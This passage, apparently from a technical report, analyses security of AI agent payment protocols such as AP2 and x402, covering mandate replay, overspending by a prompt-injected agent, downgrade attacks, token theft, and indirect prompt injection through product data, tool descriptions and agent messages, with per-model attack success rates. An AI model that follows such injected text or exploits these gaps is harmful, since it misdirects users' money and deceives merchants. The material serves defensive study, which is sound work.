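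Cancelling a leaked mandate is hard. A bank can publish a list of the credentials it has withdrawn, but a user has no easy way to inform every shop and payment firm, as Oliver points out. AP2 recommends that shopping agents let users manage their active mandates, but deleting one from the agent's storage doesn't affect copies elsewhere. Engineers can avoid the leak by logging only a mandate's hash. AP2's receipts already refer to mandates by hash.

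### Three cameras under one $50 mandate

Suppose the user signs open mandates for one camera, costing at most $50, from any of three shops. An approved camera costs $50 at each. A prompt-injected agent opens a checkout at all three shops, signs a pair of closed mandates for each, and sends everything at once. A criminal with the agent's key and a copy of the open mandates could do the same.

Each shop receives the open Checkout Mandate, with only its own entry in the merchant list revealed, and a closed Checkout Mandate for its own cart. The shop finds one approved camera, an approved merchant and valid signatures. These records don't show the two other orders. AP2's quantity rule applies to one checkout at a time, and a note in the documentation leaves preventing duplicate orders to any future extension that lets one mandate cover several checkouts.

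The credential provider receives three closed Payment Mandates, all under the same open one.

| Payment | Shop's check | Credential provider's check on the amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 to shop A | Passes | $50 is within $50, so it passes | $50 |
| $50 to shop B | Passes | $50 is within $50, so it passes | $100 |
| $50 to shop C | Passes | $50 is within $50, so it passes | $150 |

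The amount constraint applies to each payment separately, so a user who set a $50 limit can lose $150. More checkouts could increase the loss until the mandate expires or the bank declines the card. The overspending is visible only in the last column, which only the credential provider can fill in in this example. A card network could also track the total if it received the mandates, and so could a payment processor that served all three shops. If the open mandate doesn't specify a card and the user has cards with two credential providers, the agent can split the purchases between them so that neither has the full total.

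AP2 forbids all this by requiring an agent to wait for a rejection receipt before trying again. It permits credential providers, networks and payment processors to reject overlapping mandates or cancel tokens already issued, but doesn't require them to, and it doesn't mention merchants. AP2 also expects the agent to narrow the open mandate or stop using it after a successful purchase. It therefore makes the agent, which it classes as a potential attacker, responsible for counting uses of the mandate, and leaves counting optional for the parties in a position to do it. Deterministic code around the agent key would stop a model compromised by prompt injection from signing three times, but not a thief who has copied the key.

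The rule can also prevent an honest agent from completing a purchase. If the first shop accepts a mandate and then stops responding, an agent that follows AP2 can't try another shop because it hasn't received a rejection. AP2 may leave verifiers some discretion in such cases. But even a rejection doesn't guarantee that the first shop won't take payment. A dishonest shop that acts as its own payment processor could send the agent signed error receipts and still charge the payment token, and the agent would then buy a second camera elsewhere in good faith. A credential provider can prevent this by cancelling the first token before issuing another.

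### Making the credential provider count

AP2 already defines how to count purchases when the user wants several. The user signs a budget and a recurrence constraint, which sets how often the agent may buy. AP2 requires the verifier to add each new payment to the amount already spent under that mandate and to reject the payment if the total exceeds the budget. Oddly, this means verifiers have to keep a total when a user permits a series of purchases but not when the user permits only one.

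As worded, these definitions would allow a mandate for one camera to include both a recurrence constraint with a maximum of one purchase and a budget constraint of $50. A credential provider that supports both constraints would have to keep a running total. One that doesn't would have to refuse the payment, since AP2 treats unknown constraints as failed. AP2 doesn't suggest this use, and either the agent, which drafts the mandate, would have to include the extra constraints or the trusted surface would have to require them.

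Counting payments can also work better than capping their total value. In *ActWithin*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider a finance agent that must make four payouts of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer approves an alternative recipient for each payout but allows only one switch, and later decides to switch the 12-unit payout. The payouts fall due before the payment service can verify that decision, so a compromised agent has valid authority for payments to all eight recipients.

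If the service caps the total paid to alternative recipients, the cap must be at least 12, or it would block the change the payer wants. Under that cap, the agent can pay 12 to the old recipient and 4 to each of the other three alternatives, sending all 24 units to the wrong people. If the service allows only one payment to an alternative recipient, the worst loss falls to 16, the 12 plus a single 4. No rule can do better without more information, because the same payments would carry out another plan the payer approved, in which only one of the 4-unit recipients changes.

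On several sets of adapted payment data, the count reduced worst-case losses by about 3% to 17% compared with the cap. Zheng and colleagues ran their payments on a test set-up for MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet, and they caution that autonomous purchasing under AP2 doesn't by itself create the conditions they analysed. In the camera example, a count of one at the credential provider would reduce the possible loss from $150 to $50, but the agent could still spend that $50 on the wrong camera.

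### A gateway that remembers used mandates

For *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) built a verifier that does keep a record of used mandates. The eBay study appeared in February 2026, two months before AP2 0.2. Its verifier is a gateway between agents and the systems of merchants and payment firms, and every request that contains a mandate must pass through it.

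The threat model lists four threats. In same-context replay, an attacker or a faulty retry loop submits a mandate repeatedly while it is still valid. In cross-context replay, someone redirects a mandate to a different merchant or task. In context leakage, a mandate exposes more detail than necessary, which outsiders can misuse. In observability-based replay, someone with access to monitoring systems collects mandates from traces and debug logs and submits them. The list doesn't include an agent that closes one open mandate several times.

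The gateway adds two checks to the usual ones. The first uses a context hash, which records where the mandate is supposed to be used:

`context hash = SHA256(task ID ‖ agent ID ‖ merchant ID ‖ scope)`

SHA256 is a standard hash function, and the bars mean that the values are joined end to end. The signed mandate contains this hash. It also contains a nonce for the other check, which allows each mandate to pass once. For each request, the gateway does the following:

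1. It verifies the signature.
2. It rejects the mandate if its timestamp is older than a set window, such as 60 seconds.
3. It calculates the context hash again from the request itself, using the agent that has logged in, the merchant it is calling and the operation it wants. If the result differs from the signed hash, it rejects the mandate.
4. It looks for the nonce in a register and enters it if it isn't there, all in one indivisible operation. If the nonce is already there, it rejects the mandate.
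5. It forwards the request.

Step 4 has to be indivisible because two copies may arrive at the same moment. If the gateway checked the nonce first and recorded it afterwards, it could find the nonce unused for both copies. The gateway can delete a nonce once the window has passed, because step 2 will reject any later copy as too old. Lan and colleagues suggest tolerating clock differences of about five seconds, in which case the gateway must keep each nonce that much longer.

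In a simulation with a mock merchant, the gateway stopped 100% of the replay and redirection attacks and a baseline verifier stopped 0%. The table reporting these figures gives a sample of 5,000 and no false alarms. The baseline was certain to score 0% because it checked only the signature and the expiry time. Lan and colleagues deliberately left out both of the checks under test because, on their reading, AP2 didn't require them. The gateway's perfect score was almost as predictable, since looking up a nonce in the register gives a definite yes or no. These figures are good evidence that the code works when many requests arrive together, but they don't show how many real payment systems are open to replay.

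In a further test of each check separately, the nonce stopped exact repeats but missed redirection, because a mandate that a thief takes elsewhere before its first use still has an unused nonce. The context hash stopped redirection but let exact repeats through.

The checks add little delay. At 10,000 transactions a second, the gateway took about 3.8 milliseconds on average. A breakdown at that rate attributes about 2.5 milliseconds to the signature, 1.0 to the register and 0.2 to the context hash. Any verifier has to check the signature anyway, so the other two checks add little more than a millisecond.

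The storage estimate is less convincing. The register peaked at about 12 megabytes, and Lan and colleagues conclude that its size depends on peak traffic rather than the number of past transactions. But each run lasted only ten seconds, so the register could never hold more than 100,000 nonces, however long the window. At the same rate and size per nonce, a firm in continuous operation would need about 72 megabytes for a 60-second window and about 4.3 gigabytes for a one-hour window, either of which it could afford with that much traffic.

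Version 0.2 now covers part of what the gateway does by requiring a comparison of `checkout_hash` and `transaction_id`. A baseline that made this comparison should catch a mandate attached to another shop's cart, though it could still accept an exact repeat. The one-use register is therefore now the more relevant half of the design. The design still wouldn't stop the purchase of three cameras, because each closed mandate would have a new nonce and the right context for its own shop. The credential provider would also have to record uses of the open mandate to catch that.

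Such a gateway has two practical problems. First, it uses up the nonce before the payment goes through, so if the merchant's system then fails, the agent needs a newly signed mandate. A user who is present would then have to approve the purchase again. Second, Lan and colleagues describe the gateway as compatible with AP2's existing mandate format, but it needs a signed context hash, which AP2's mandates don't define. An implementer could probably use the checkout hash and the nonce in AP2's examples instead.

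### Falling back to version 0.1

The defences in version 0.2 are useful only if an attacker can't get the agent to use version 0.1. Aviv and colleagues demonstrated a look-alike merchant address (T-27 in their list) that leads a careless agent to do so. In this downgrade attack, two parties that could have used a stronger protocol end up with a weaker one, and neither the user nor the real merchant is warned.

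The downgrade alone doesn't get the attacker a payment, because they still have to reuse or redirect a mandate from the weakened session. The attack needs no tool server, marketplace or team of agents, so even the simplest AP2 deployment is exposed if its agent matches addresses loosely.

The other verifiers may still prevent the loss. AP2 requires implementations to match a mandate's type exactly, including its version suffix, so a credential provider that accepts only the types defined in version 0.2 should refuse an older Payment Mandate regardless of what the agent and the fake shop have agreed. The danger is greatest at firms that accept both versions while their customers upgrade.

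### Collecting a rival's payment tokens

An attacker can also replay the reference to a transaction without having the mandate. In another demonstration by Aviv and colleagues, a payments platform runs one credential provider for all the merchants it hosts. The attacker is a small merchant with a genuine shop and a legitimate connection to the platform, and it wants the payment tokens of a rival's customers.

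When the credential provider approves a checkout, it saves the payment token in a data store that all the merchants share. It files each entry under the token and transaction reference but does not record which merchant the entry belongs to. The attacker gathers transaction references during its own ordinary checkouts, then submits them to the credential provider over its own connection. The provider finds a matching approval for each one and returns the token without checking whether the caller is the merchant in that transaction. One of the tokens belongs to the rival's customer. The platform signs the reply in its own name, so the audit trail shows that the platform issued a credential but not who received it.

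In this threat, T-42, the attacker doesn't need to forge a role, because merchants on the platform may call this function. The customer approved the purchase and the credential provider verified the original mandate correctly, but the provider then treated knowledge of a reference as permission to collect the result. Aviv and colleagues don't explain how a merchant's own checkouts would reveal a rival's references. If the references are AP2's checkout hashes, the attacker can't realistically guess them and would need a leak.

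The stolen token may be hard to spend because AP2 requires the payment processor to confirm that a token belongs to the checkout it is paying for. A compliant processor should refuse to use the rival's token for the attacker's goods. Aviv and colleagues accordingly class the attack mainly as a breach of confidentiality, but add that it can extend an authorisation beyond its proper scope if the credential provider applies one merchant's approval to another.

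To fix the flaw, the credential provider labels every entry with its merchant and answers only when the caller's verified identity matches the label. Aviv and colleagues also recommend deriving each token with a merchant-specific key and naming the merchant in the audit trail. AP2 describes automatic retrieval of Checkout Mandates for disputes as a useful future feature. If added, it will need the same care, because the agent, the merchant and several payment firms all hold the proposed lookup key, `transaction_id`.

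## Stablecoin payments and the limits a wallet signature leaves out

When an agent pays by card, the firm that issued the payment token can check the merchant, amount and expiry before any money moves. Stablecoin payments usually have no firm in a position to make these checks. A stablecoin is a digital token designed to hold the value of a currency, most often the US dollar. A blockchain program called a token contract records how many tokens each owner has and moves them when it receives a valid signature from the owner's wallet. The contract never receives the mandate, so it can enforce a limit only if the wallet signed that limit too.

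### Attaching a payment to a web request

The most widely used protocol for such payments is x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase launched in May 2025. Its name comes from the web's long-unused status code 402, "Payment Required". AP2 has an extension for paying through x402. A payment usually goes like this:

1. The agent requests a page or a piece of data.
2. The server replies with code 402, a price, the token it accepts and the address to pay.
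3. The agent's wallet signs a payment authorisation, and the agent repeats its request with the authorisation attached.
4. The server passes the authorisation to a facilitator, a third party that checks it, submits it to the blockchain and pays the transaction fee.
5. The server delivers what the agent asked for.

When it announced version 2, the x402 project reported more than 100 million payments within a few months. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) put the total at about 130 million by May 2026, although monthly volume had fallen since peaking in late 2025.

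The authorisation in step 3 normally follows *ERC-3009* (Kim, Britz and Knott, 2020), a proposed standard for Ethereum tokens that many developers call EIP-3009. USDC, the dollar stablecoin behind most x402 payments, supports it. The wallet signs six fields: the payer, the payee, the amount, a start time, an end time and a nonce. The signer chooses the nonce, and the token contract accepts each nonce only once.

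EIP-3009 lets anybody submit an authorisation made for `transferWithAuthorization`, but only the payee can submit one made for `receiveWithAuthorization`. According to the text of EIP-3009, this restriction protects against front-running, in which a stranger submits the payment first. The standard x402 scheme, "exact", uses `transferWithAuthorization` because the facilitator is not the payee.

Anyone who holds a copy of an x402 authorisation can therefore use it, but they cannot change the payee or the amount without invalidating the signature. *Scheme*, the specification for exact payments, accordingly limits the facilitator to broadcasting the transaction. A thief who copies the authorisation for a $45 camera can only use it to send $45 from the user to the camera shop.

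### The authority gap

The mandates for that camera also identify the order, which the wallet's signature does not. Nor does the signature say which facilitator should submit the payment. You, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Unbound*, call this difference the authority gap. They compare two sets of possible events on the blockchain:

`authority gap = events the signature makes possible − events the mandate allows`

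A mandate to pay the shop $45 allows at most one payment of $45, to that shop, within the time limit and through the chosen facilitator. The gap contains everything else that an attacker with the signature could make the blockchain accept. If the gap is empty, You and colleagues call the signature "mandate-exact".

The tests cover nine classes of violation, which can overlap. The table compares three ways of authorising a payment. One is an unlimited approval, in which the payer lets another account withdraw any amount at any time. Another is a commitment-bound authorisation, which ties the signature to the mandate's terms and to one facilitator.

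| Violation | Unlimited approval | Standard x402 | Commitment-bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money goes to the wrong payee | Possible | Blocked | Blocked |
| One transfer exceeds the agreed amount | Possible | Blocked | Blocked |
| Transfers together exceed the agreed amount | Possible | Blocked | Blocked |
| Payment happens after expiry | Possible | Blocked | Blocked |
| The wrong party submits the payment | Blocked | Possible | Blocked |
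| Payment counts towards another order at the same price | Possible | Possible | Blocked |
| Payment happens on another blockchain | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Further withdrawals remain possible afterwards | Possible | Blocked | Blocked |
| Payment happens after the payer cancels | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Cancellation works only if it reaches the blockchain before the payment does. The nine classes also don't cover every violation. For example, an approval for exactly $45 would let the spender take $20 and then $25, which stays within every limit on the amount, but the mandate describes a single payment.

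You et al. predicted which of nine violations each of 12 payment configurations would block, then attacked local copies of the contract code in use on Base, a blockchain network run by Coinbase. They skipped two of the 108 combinations because an ordinary approval already names its blockchain, and ran each of the other 106 with 300 randomly generated mandates. All 31,800 trials matched the predictions.

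The 300 trials within each cell always gave the same result, so You and colleagues recommend treating the results as 106 checks of the code. A successful attack proves that a violation is possible, but a failed one is weaker evidence, because another attack might have worked and the same team wrote both the predictions and the attacks. The "blocked" entries therefore rest mainly on reasoning about the contracts' rules.

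### What live payments expose

To see which kind of authorisation people use, You and colleagues sampled 26,653 redeemed USDC authorisations on Base, in 60 short periods between 4 May and 16 November 2026. Of these, 98.7% could have been redeemed by anyone who held the signature. Most went directly through `transferWithAuthorization`, and another 11.9% went through a contract that batches payments and relies on the same function. None of the payments You and colleagues could attribute to x402 used the alternative, which only the payee can redeem.

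This figure measures exposure, not how often anyone exploited it. The median payment was also only about half a cent, so these payments are better evidence of how agents buy data than of how they buy cameras.

Someone who intercepts an authorisation can submit it before the facilitator does, which may cause the server to treat a paid request as unpaid. They can also hold it back and submit it later. At redemption, the median authorisation had 296 seconds left before it expired, but 0.6% had more than 30 days. They can also present the payment for one order as payment for another at the same price.

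The last trick works if the merchant checks only the payee and amount. In equal-length slices of the sample, 40.1% of authorisations overlapped with another that had the same payer, payee and amount. A merchant that checked only the payee and amount couldn't tell the two apart, but one that also recorded which nonce arrived with which request could.

### Putting the order in the nonce

x402 clients normally choose a random nonce, but the token contract accepts any value that the payer hasn't used before. The wallet can therefore hash the mandate's terms, including the merchant, amount and order, and use the result as the nonce, so that its signature covers those terms as well. The merchant calculates the same hash from its own quote and accepts the payment only if the two match.

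In the tests by You and colleagues, this change alone reduced successful order substitutions from 300 out of 300 to zero. It requires no new contract, but two identical purchases need different order numbers because they would otherwise produce the same nonce. *Using the ERC 3009 permit nonce for intent witness data*, a post on an Ethereum developers' forum, proposes the same technique for trades on a cryptocurrency exchange.

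Ling and colleagues propose adding a hash of the whole web request to the signed message as a new field. That would also connect the payment to what the agent requested. But the list of fields is fixed in existing token contracts, so putting the hash in the nonce is easier.

### Choosing who may submit the payment

A hash in the nonce doesn't stop a stranger from submitting the payment, because the token contract can't read the facilitator's name from it. To prevent this, the wallet has to sign for `receiveWithAuthorization`, which only the payee can call. A merchant with an ordinary account would then have to submit the payment itself and pay the fee, so the facilitator would be of little use.

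An intermediary contract solves this problem. The wallet names the contract as payee, and the facilitator gives the contract the mandate's terms. In a single transaction, the contract checks that the caller is the chosen facilitator and that the mandate is in date, calculates the nonce from the terms, collects the money and forwards it to the merchant. If the facilitator substitutes another merchant's address, the calculated nonce changes, so the signature no longer matches and the payment fails.

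Coinbase's Commerce Payments Protocol already combines a terms hash with an intermediary contract. According to Base, the contract first locks the buyer's funds and then releases them to the merchant, bringing the card industry's two-step process to blockchains. The protocol accounted for only 0.5% of the authorisations in You et al.'s sample.

You et al. also built Mandatelock, a smaller contract that handles only immediate payments. It has no owner and nobody can upgrade it. In tests, it rejected all 10,800 attempts with an altered mandate. Of another 1,200 with a genuine mandate, it accepted the 233 that came from a permitted caller at a permitted time.

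You and colleagues also proved that such a contract enforces the signed mandate exactly, provided that the token works as specified, the cryptography is secure and the signer is honest. Their model covers only single payments of a fixed amount, so it fits a closed mandate but excludes spending caps and recurring purchases. If an agent turns one open mandate into three closed mandates, each for a camera, Mandatelock could enforce all three payments correctly without detecting that the user wanted only one camera.

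Binding the facilitator also removes a fallback, since only that facilitator can submit the authorisation. Under standard x402, the merchant can submit it if the facilitator stops working. A bound facilitator still can't redirect the money, and a short expiry time limits the delay. Coinbase's facilitator handled 92.5% of the x402 payments in the sample, so an outage there could hold up many purchases.

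### A contract's address in place of the merchant's

The intermediary contract has a less obvious drawback when the user approves a payment. The wallet shows the fields it is about to sign, and the payee field now contains the contract's address. In a test with one version of MetaMask, a popular cryptocurrency wallet, You and colleagues found that the screen showed the merchant's address for a direct payment but the contract's address for a payment through Mandatelock. When they changed only the order, nothing on the screen changed except the nonce, which looks like a random string of characters.

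The user therefore can't tell from this screen whether the money will reach the camera shop. The blockchain enforces the hashed terms, but the user has to trust whatever software calculated the hash. If that software is malicious, it can hash the wrong merchant's address, and the contract will pay that merchant. You et al. assign the hash calculation to the credential provider in AP2, or to a wallet that can interpret mandates.

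Wallets could solve the display problem by accepting the mandate with the payment request, recalculating the hash and showing the merchant, order and amount behind it. A merchant could also run its own receiving contract, so that the payee field contains the merchant's address. With Permit2, another payment system for Ethereum tokens, the signed message can name the merchant, but the payer must first give the Permit2 contract a standing allowance, which phishing attacks exploit.

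The extra fee matters mainly for very small payments. You et al. estimate that settlement costs $0.00072 with a standard x402 transfer, $0.00090 with Mandatelock and $0.00138 with the Commerce Payments Protocol. Mandatelock would raise the fee for the median payment in their sample from about 13% of the price to 16%, but the difference is negligible for a $45 camera.

### When the buyer pays and gets nothing

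An outsider can make a buyer pay for a request that the server then refuses. Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, demonstrated this on a test network. They copied an authorisation from a request to a live service and submitted it before the facilitator did. The payer lost 0.0001 test USDC. The service then tried to collect the payment, failed because the nonce had already been used, and demanded payment again.

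The attacker gains nothing directly and pays a transaction fee of around a cent. The merchant receives the money without delivering anything, and the buyer depends on the merchant for a refund because exact payments are irreversible. The attacker also has to see the authorisation in time. The main networks x402 uses have no public queue of pending transactions, as Ling and colleagues note, so the attacker would need access to the web request, perhaps through a proxy server or a log.

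A buyer can lose more under "upto", a separate x402 scheme for services whose price depends on use. The wallet signs a maximum amount, and the merchant collects what it is owed after each call. Ling and colleagues found that these authorisations had no per-call nonce, so someone who captured a $1 authorisation for a service that costs one cent a call could make up to 99 further calls at the buyer's expense. This replay worked in all ten trials.

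The buyer can also choose the wrong service before signing anything. Li and colleagues added one listing with carefully written descriptions to each category of a simulated service directory, and three language models each chose the added listing about 70% of the time.

### When the merchant delivers without payment

Dishonest buyers can replay an authorisation against the merchant. The token contract accepts the authorisation's nonce only once, but the merchant's web server may deliver several times before the payment settles. Li and colleagues sent 1,000 copies of one authorisation to a live service on a test network. In their most successful round, the service delivered 248 times and received one payment of $0.001.

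Ling and colleagues found much less duplication when they tested Coinbase's production facilitator with their own merchant server. They ran 50 rounds of 20 simultaneous requests, and 6% of the rounds produced two deliveries for one payment. The severity probably depends heavily on the server's software. A server can prevent duplicate deliveries with a one-use register like the one Lan and colleagues built, as long as it records the payment before it delivers anything.

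Merchants can also lose control over what a payment buys. Ling and colleagues signed a payment for one resource and used it to obtain another at the same price, succeeding in all 100 rounds. They found that none of Coinbase's four official software kits properly checked that a payment matched the requested resource. The Java version compared the two, but it read the resource's name from an unsigned part of the message, which an attacker can edit.

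The merchant still receives the right amount, so this attack matters only if the buyer shouldn't have had the second resource, for example because it was sold out or restricted to certain customers. Of the 868 hosts that Ling and colleagues examined in Coinbase's public directory, 38% offered several resources at the same price. Substitution could work on those hosts, although the researchers didn't test each one.

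The upto scheme exposes merchants to larger losses because they check the buyer's allowance without reserving any of it. Ling and colleagues set an allowance of one cent on a live AI service run by Thirdweb, then sent 50 requests at once. All 50 passed the check, and the service delivered answers worth about 4.7 cents. It collected about a tenth of a cent from four requests before the other 46 payments failed, so it lost almost 98% of what it was owed. In a separate test, where the facilitator limited how many payments the service could collect each second, the service delivered 50 answers but collected payment for only five.

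Some merchants deliver before the blockchain has made a payment final. In simulations by Li and colleagues, up to 5.18% of such deliveries went unpaid, but the simulations assumed a 5% chance that the network would reverse recent transactions. They saw no natural reversals on the test network, so the figure is not an estimate of losses on live networks.

Ordinary web caches can also leak paid content. When Li and colleagues let a standard caching server store a paid response, the server returned it for all 1,000 unpaid requests that followed. A one-line instruction not to store the response prevented every leak.

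### What developers have fixed

Ling and colleagues reported their findings to Coinbase in November 2025 and to Thirdweb in January 2026. Li and colleagues also reported theirs to Coinbase. In February 2026, Coinbase corrected faults in its developer kit that produced invalid signatures when several payments ran at once. In March, x402's developers added a cache that keeps a record of payments on the Solana blockchain for 120 seconds, which catches many duplicates there. Ling and colleagues describe the cache as a partial fix and propose an equivalent for Ethereum-based networks such as Base.

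Binding a payment to a particular facilitator is harder. Li and colleagues suggest routing EIP-3009 payments through a contract that checks the caller and then uses `transferWithAuthorization`. As described, a thief could still submit the same signature directly to the token contract. To prevent this, the routing contract has to use the function that only the payee can call, as Mandatelock and the Commerce Payments Protocol do.

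Li and colleagues found that, for payments through Permit2, x402's contract for the upto scheme already checks which facilitator is calling it. The contract for exact payments did not make this check, and neither does the reference code in *Scheme*.

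## Steering the shopping agent with injected instructions

A verifier that enforces every signed limit will still approve whatever the agent chooses within those limits. An attacker can influence that choice by putting the right text in front of the language model that makes it, without needing a stolen key, a copied mandate or a careless verifier. AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent this. Tests still support that assumption, although the newest models are much harder to fool than those in the published studies of agent payments.

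Prompt injection is direct when the user types the hostile instructions and indirect when they are in material the agent reads while it works. Shopping agents mainly face the indirect kind, since users have little reason to sabotage their own purchases.

### How hostile text reaches the agent

The simplest way to inject an instruction is through a product description, which the merchant writes and the agent has to read to compare cameras. The merchant can hide the instruction in a data field that human shoppers never see. Other people can inject instructions through reviews or through documents that the agent retrieves from a search database. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's safety tests published in July 2026, Anthropic points out that one instruction on a public web page can compromise any agent that processes it, so the attacker doesn't have to choose specific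 victims.

Tool servers give the agent a description of what each function does and when to call it, and return a result for each call. Aviv and colleagues treat poisoned descriptions as a separate threat (T-2 in their list) because they persist and models give them a lot of weight as instructions. A hostile tool description can affect every purchase that uses the server, whereas a hostile camera listing matters only if the agent comes across that camera.

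A poisoned result does not last as long, but if the shopping agent and the merchant's agent share a tool server, one result can mislead both and leak transaction details from one to the other. Text from a tool server can change what the shopping agent buys. It may also alter the values the agent passes to a function (T-4) or trigger a call before the user has consented (T-5).

Other agents are a third source of injected instructions. In the simplest AP2 deployment, with one shopping agent, one merchant's agent and no tool servers, the merchant's messages are the main route for an attack. The shopping agent can't ignore these messages because it builds its cart from them. Larger systems divide the shopping agent into several smaller ones, perhaps one that watches prices and another that buys. If the first copies a hostile instruction into its summary, the second receives it from a source it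 normally trusts. Aviv and colleagues describe chains of these smaller agents in which each step is acceptable by itself but the final mandate exceeds what the user wanted (T-9).

Stored memory lets an attack take effect long after the agent read the text. An agent might read on a shop's page that the shop is the user's regular supplier, save that as a preference and act on it a month later. By then the page may have changed, and unless the agent recorded the note's source, it can't distinguish the note from something the user said. An attacker can also weaken the developer's original instructions without contradicting them, by adding a very long text after them or by shifting a conversation gradually over many turns (T-3).

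### Persuasion without an instruction

Some hostile text contains only product claims, such as an invented battery life or a warning that a competitor's camera is about to be recalled, and nothing that looks like a command. Aviv and colleagues list a related threat, T-48, in which language that passes the agent's safety filters plants a harmful aim in its long-term memory or convinces another agent to lower its defences. They support T-48 by reasoning, since none of their five published demonstrations covers it.

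Li and colleagues planted listings in a simulated service directory, and the listings' success suggests that well-chosen wording can be enough to steer an agent. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) reported in November that AI bots were accidentally steering shoppers towards fake shops that scammers had built with AI. In such cases, a convincing shop may be enough without any instructions to the bot.

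Persuasion is harder to filter out than injected commands. A filter can search for text that addresses the model or tells it what to do, but a false claim about battery life reads like a true one. To detect it, the agent would have to compare the claim with another source, such as the manufacturer's specifications. Honest merchants also write to persuade, so a rule that blocked all persuasive text would block most product pages.

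### Why the signatures still verify

In the earlier example, planted text leads the agent to choose the worst of several approved cameras, at $49, while the user is away. The agent makes this choice before anyone signs a record of this particular purchase, so each later check compares records that all describe the wrong camera.

| Check | Why it passes |
|---|---|
| Merchant's signature on the checkout | The merchant really is offering this camera at $49 |
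| User's signature on the open mandates | The agent has not changed the limits |
| Agent's signature on the closed mandates | The agent really did close them, with its own key |
| `checkout_hash` and `transaction_id` | The agent took both values from the checkout it had already chosen |
| Constraints | The camera and shop are on the approved lists, and $49 is below $50 |

If the user is present, they have a chance to notice, but the trusted surface shows the camera the agent picked, not the better ones it passed over. A user who delegated the comparison to save time may have no reason to object.

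The checks stop an injection that pushes the agent outside its signed limits, for example to pay an unlisted payee. Ordinary stablecoin payments lack this protection. If the agent controls the wallet and has accepted an attacker's address, the blockchain will carry out the transfer as signed.

### A planted product in an AP2 system

In *Whispers of Wealth* (January 2026), Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta tested injection on a working shopping system they built to AP2's version 0.1 specification, using its process for a user who is present. The system had four agents: a shopping agent, a merchant, a credential provider and a payment processor. All four ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast, low-cost Google model. Every trial began with the same request for outdoor basketball shoes.

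In the first attack, a malicious merchant hid an instruction in its product data telling the model to rank that merchant's product first. The planted product came first in all ten trials, while the ten trials without the instruction produced no irrelevant recommendations. Ten trials are enough to show that the attack works, but too few to measure its success rate precisely (the 95% confidence interval is about 72% to 100%).

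In six of the ten trials, the planted product clearly conflicted with what the user wanted, for example because it was the wrong brand. In the other four, it partly fitted the request, so it is harder to isolate the instruction's influence. Counting only the six clear cases gives a rate of 60%, with an interval of roughly 31% to 83%. This count is probably too cautious, given the results without the instruction.

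Debi and colleagues measured which product the agent ranked first, not which one the user bought. Users still have to approve the cart, and some would have rejected shoes of the wrong brand. The result shows that a merchant can control the recommendation, which is worth a lot commercially, but not how often a sale would follow. AP2 0.2 wouldn't have prevented the manipulation, because the agent ranks products before any closed mandate exists.

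In the second attack, a malicious user typed instructions meant to make the system hand over other customers' stored data. In two of ten trials (95% interval about 6% to 51%), the system accepted the identity the user claimed and retrieved that person's data without checking again. In three more trials, it made a partial attempt to get the data.

This is a failure of access control. It isn't agent coercion, because the attacker is the agent's own principal and the victims are other customers. The system let a language model decide whose records to fetch, when ordinary code could have checked the request against the logged-in user's identity. Debi and colleagues recommend this kind of independent check on sensitive calls, which has to run outside the model so that injected text can't influence it.

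### The same attack on eight models

Louck compared eight models from five developers in a test published in July 2026. Unlike a test of one model, this comparison can show how much the results depend on the model. The test used the CoralOS agent marketplace, not AP2. CoralOS downloads descriptions of the agents for hire without checking a signature, so a rogue marketplace can put anything in them. In the test, the description of a payment service gave a plausible reason for sending the money to the attacker's address.

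Louck wrote three versions of the text, which presented the false address as a compliance rule, a technical override or an order from an authority. Louck tested each version on each model 20 times at each of three temperature settings, which control how much a model's answers vary. This made 180 trials per model and 1,440 in total, none of which moved real money. A simple program counted a trial as a success only if the model chose the attacker's address for the payment, so a refusal that quoted the address didn't count.

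| Model | Developer | Chose the attacker's address | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | OpenAI | 100% | 98–100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 100% | 98–100% |
| Mistral Large | Mistral | 99% | 97–100% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 68% | 61–74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 10% | 6–15% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Anthropic | 0% | 0–2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 0% | 0–2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 0% | 0–2% |

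Gemini 2.5 Flash, which failed every time in this test, is also the model Debi and colleagues used for all four of their agents. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro never chose the attacker's address. The tasks differ, since an instruction to rank a product first is less suspicious than one to redirect a payment, but the comparison suggests that the attack's perfect score in the AP2 study depended heavily on the model.

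Louck concludes that safety training matters more than model size. The results show that size is a poor predictor of resistance to injected instructions, because the small Claude 3 Haiku resisted every attempt while GPT-4o usually complied. They are weaker evidence about safety training, which the study didn't measure. Llama 3.3, which Louck describes as not safety-trained, resisted far better than GPT-4o.

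Louck also warns that companies using cheap models face the highest risk. This is true of GPT-4o mini, but the cheapest model tested, Llama 3.3, failed in only 10% of trials, and Claude 3 Haiku cost slightly less to run than Gemini 2.5 Flash. A company that tests models first can evidently save money without choosing one of the most vulnerable.

The intervals in the table understate the real uncertainty because they cover only each model's responses to three particular texts, and an attacker could write others. A model with zero successful attacks in 180 trials may still follow instructions in a different text.

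### How far the rates have fallen

The models in both studies are out of date. The best recent figures come from a benchmark that Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, built with the UK and US governments' AI institutes and several AI developers. It grew out of a public competition in which people tried to hijack agents with indirect injections (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark's 28 scenarios test whether injected text can lead an agent to do irreversible harm, including making unintended financial transactions. Anthropic ran 1,130 of the most transferable attacks against its own and competitors' models.

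| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT 5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

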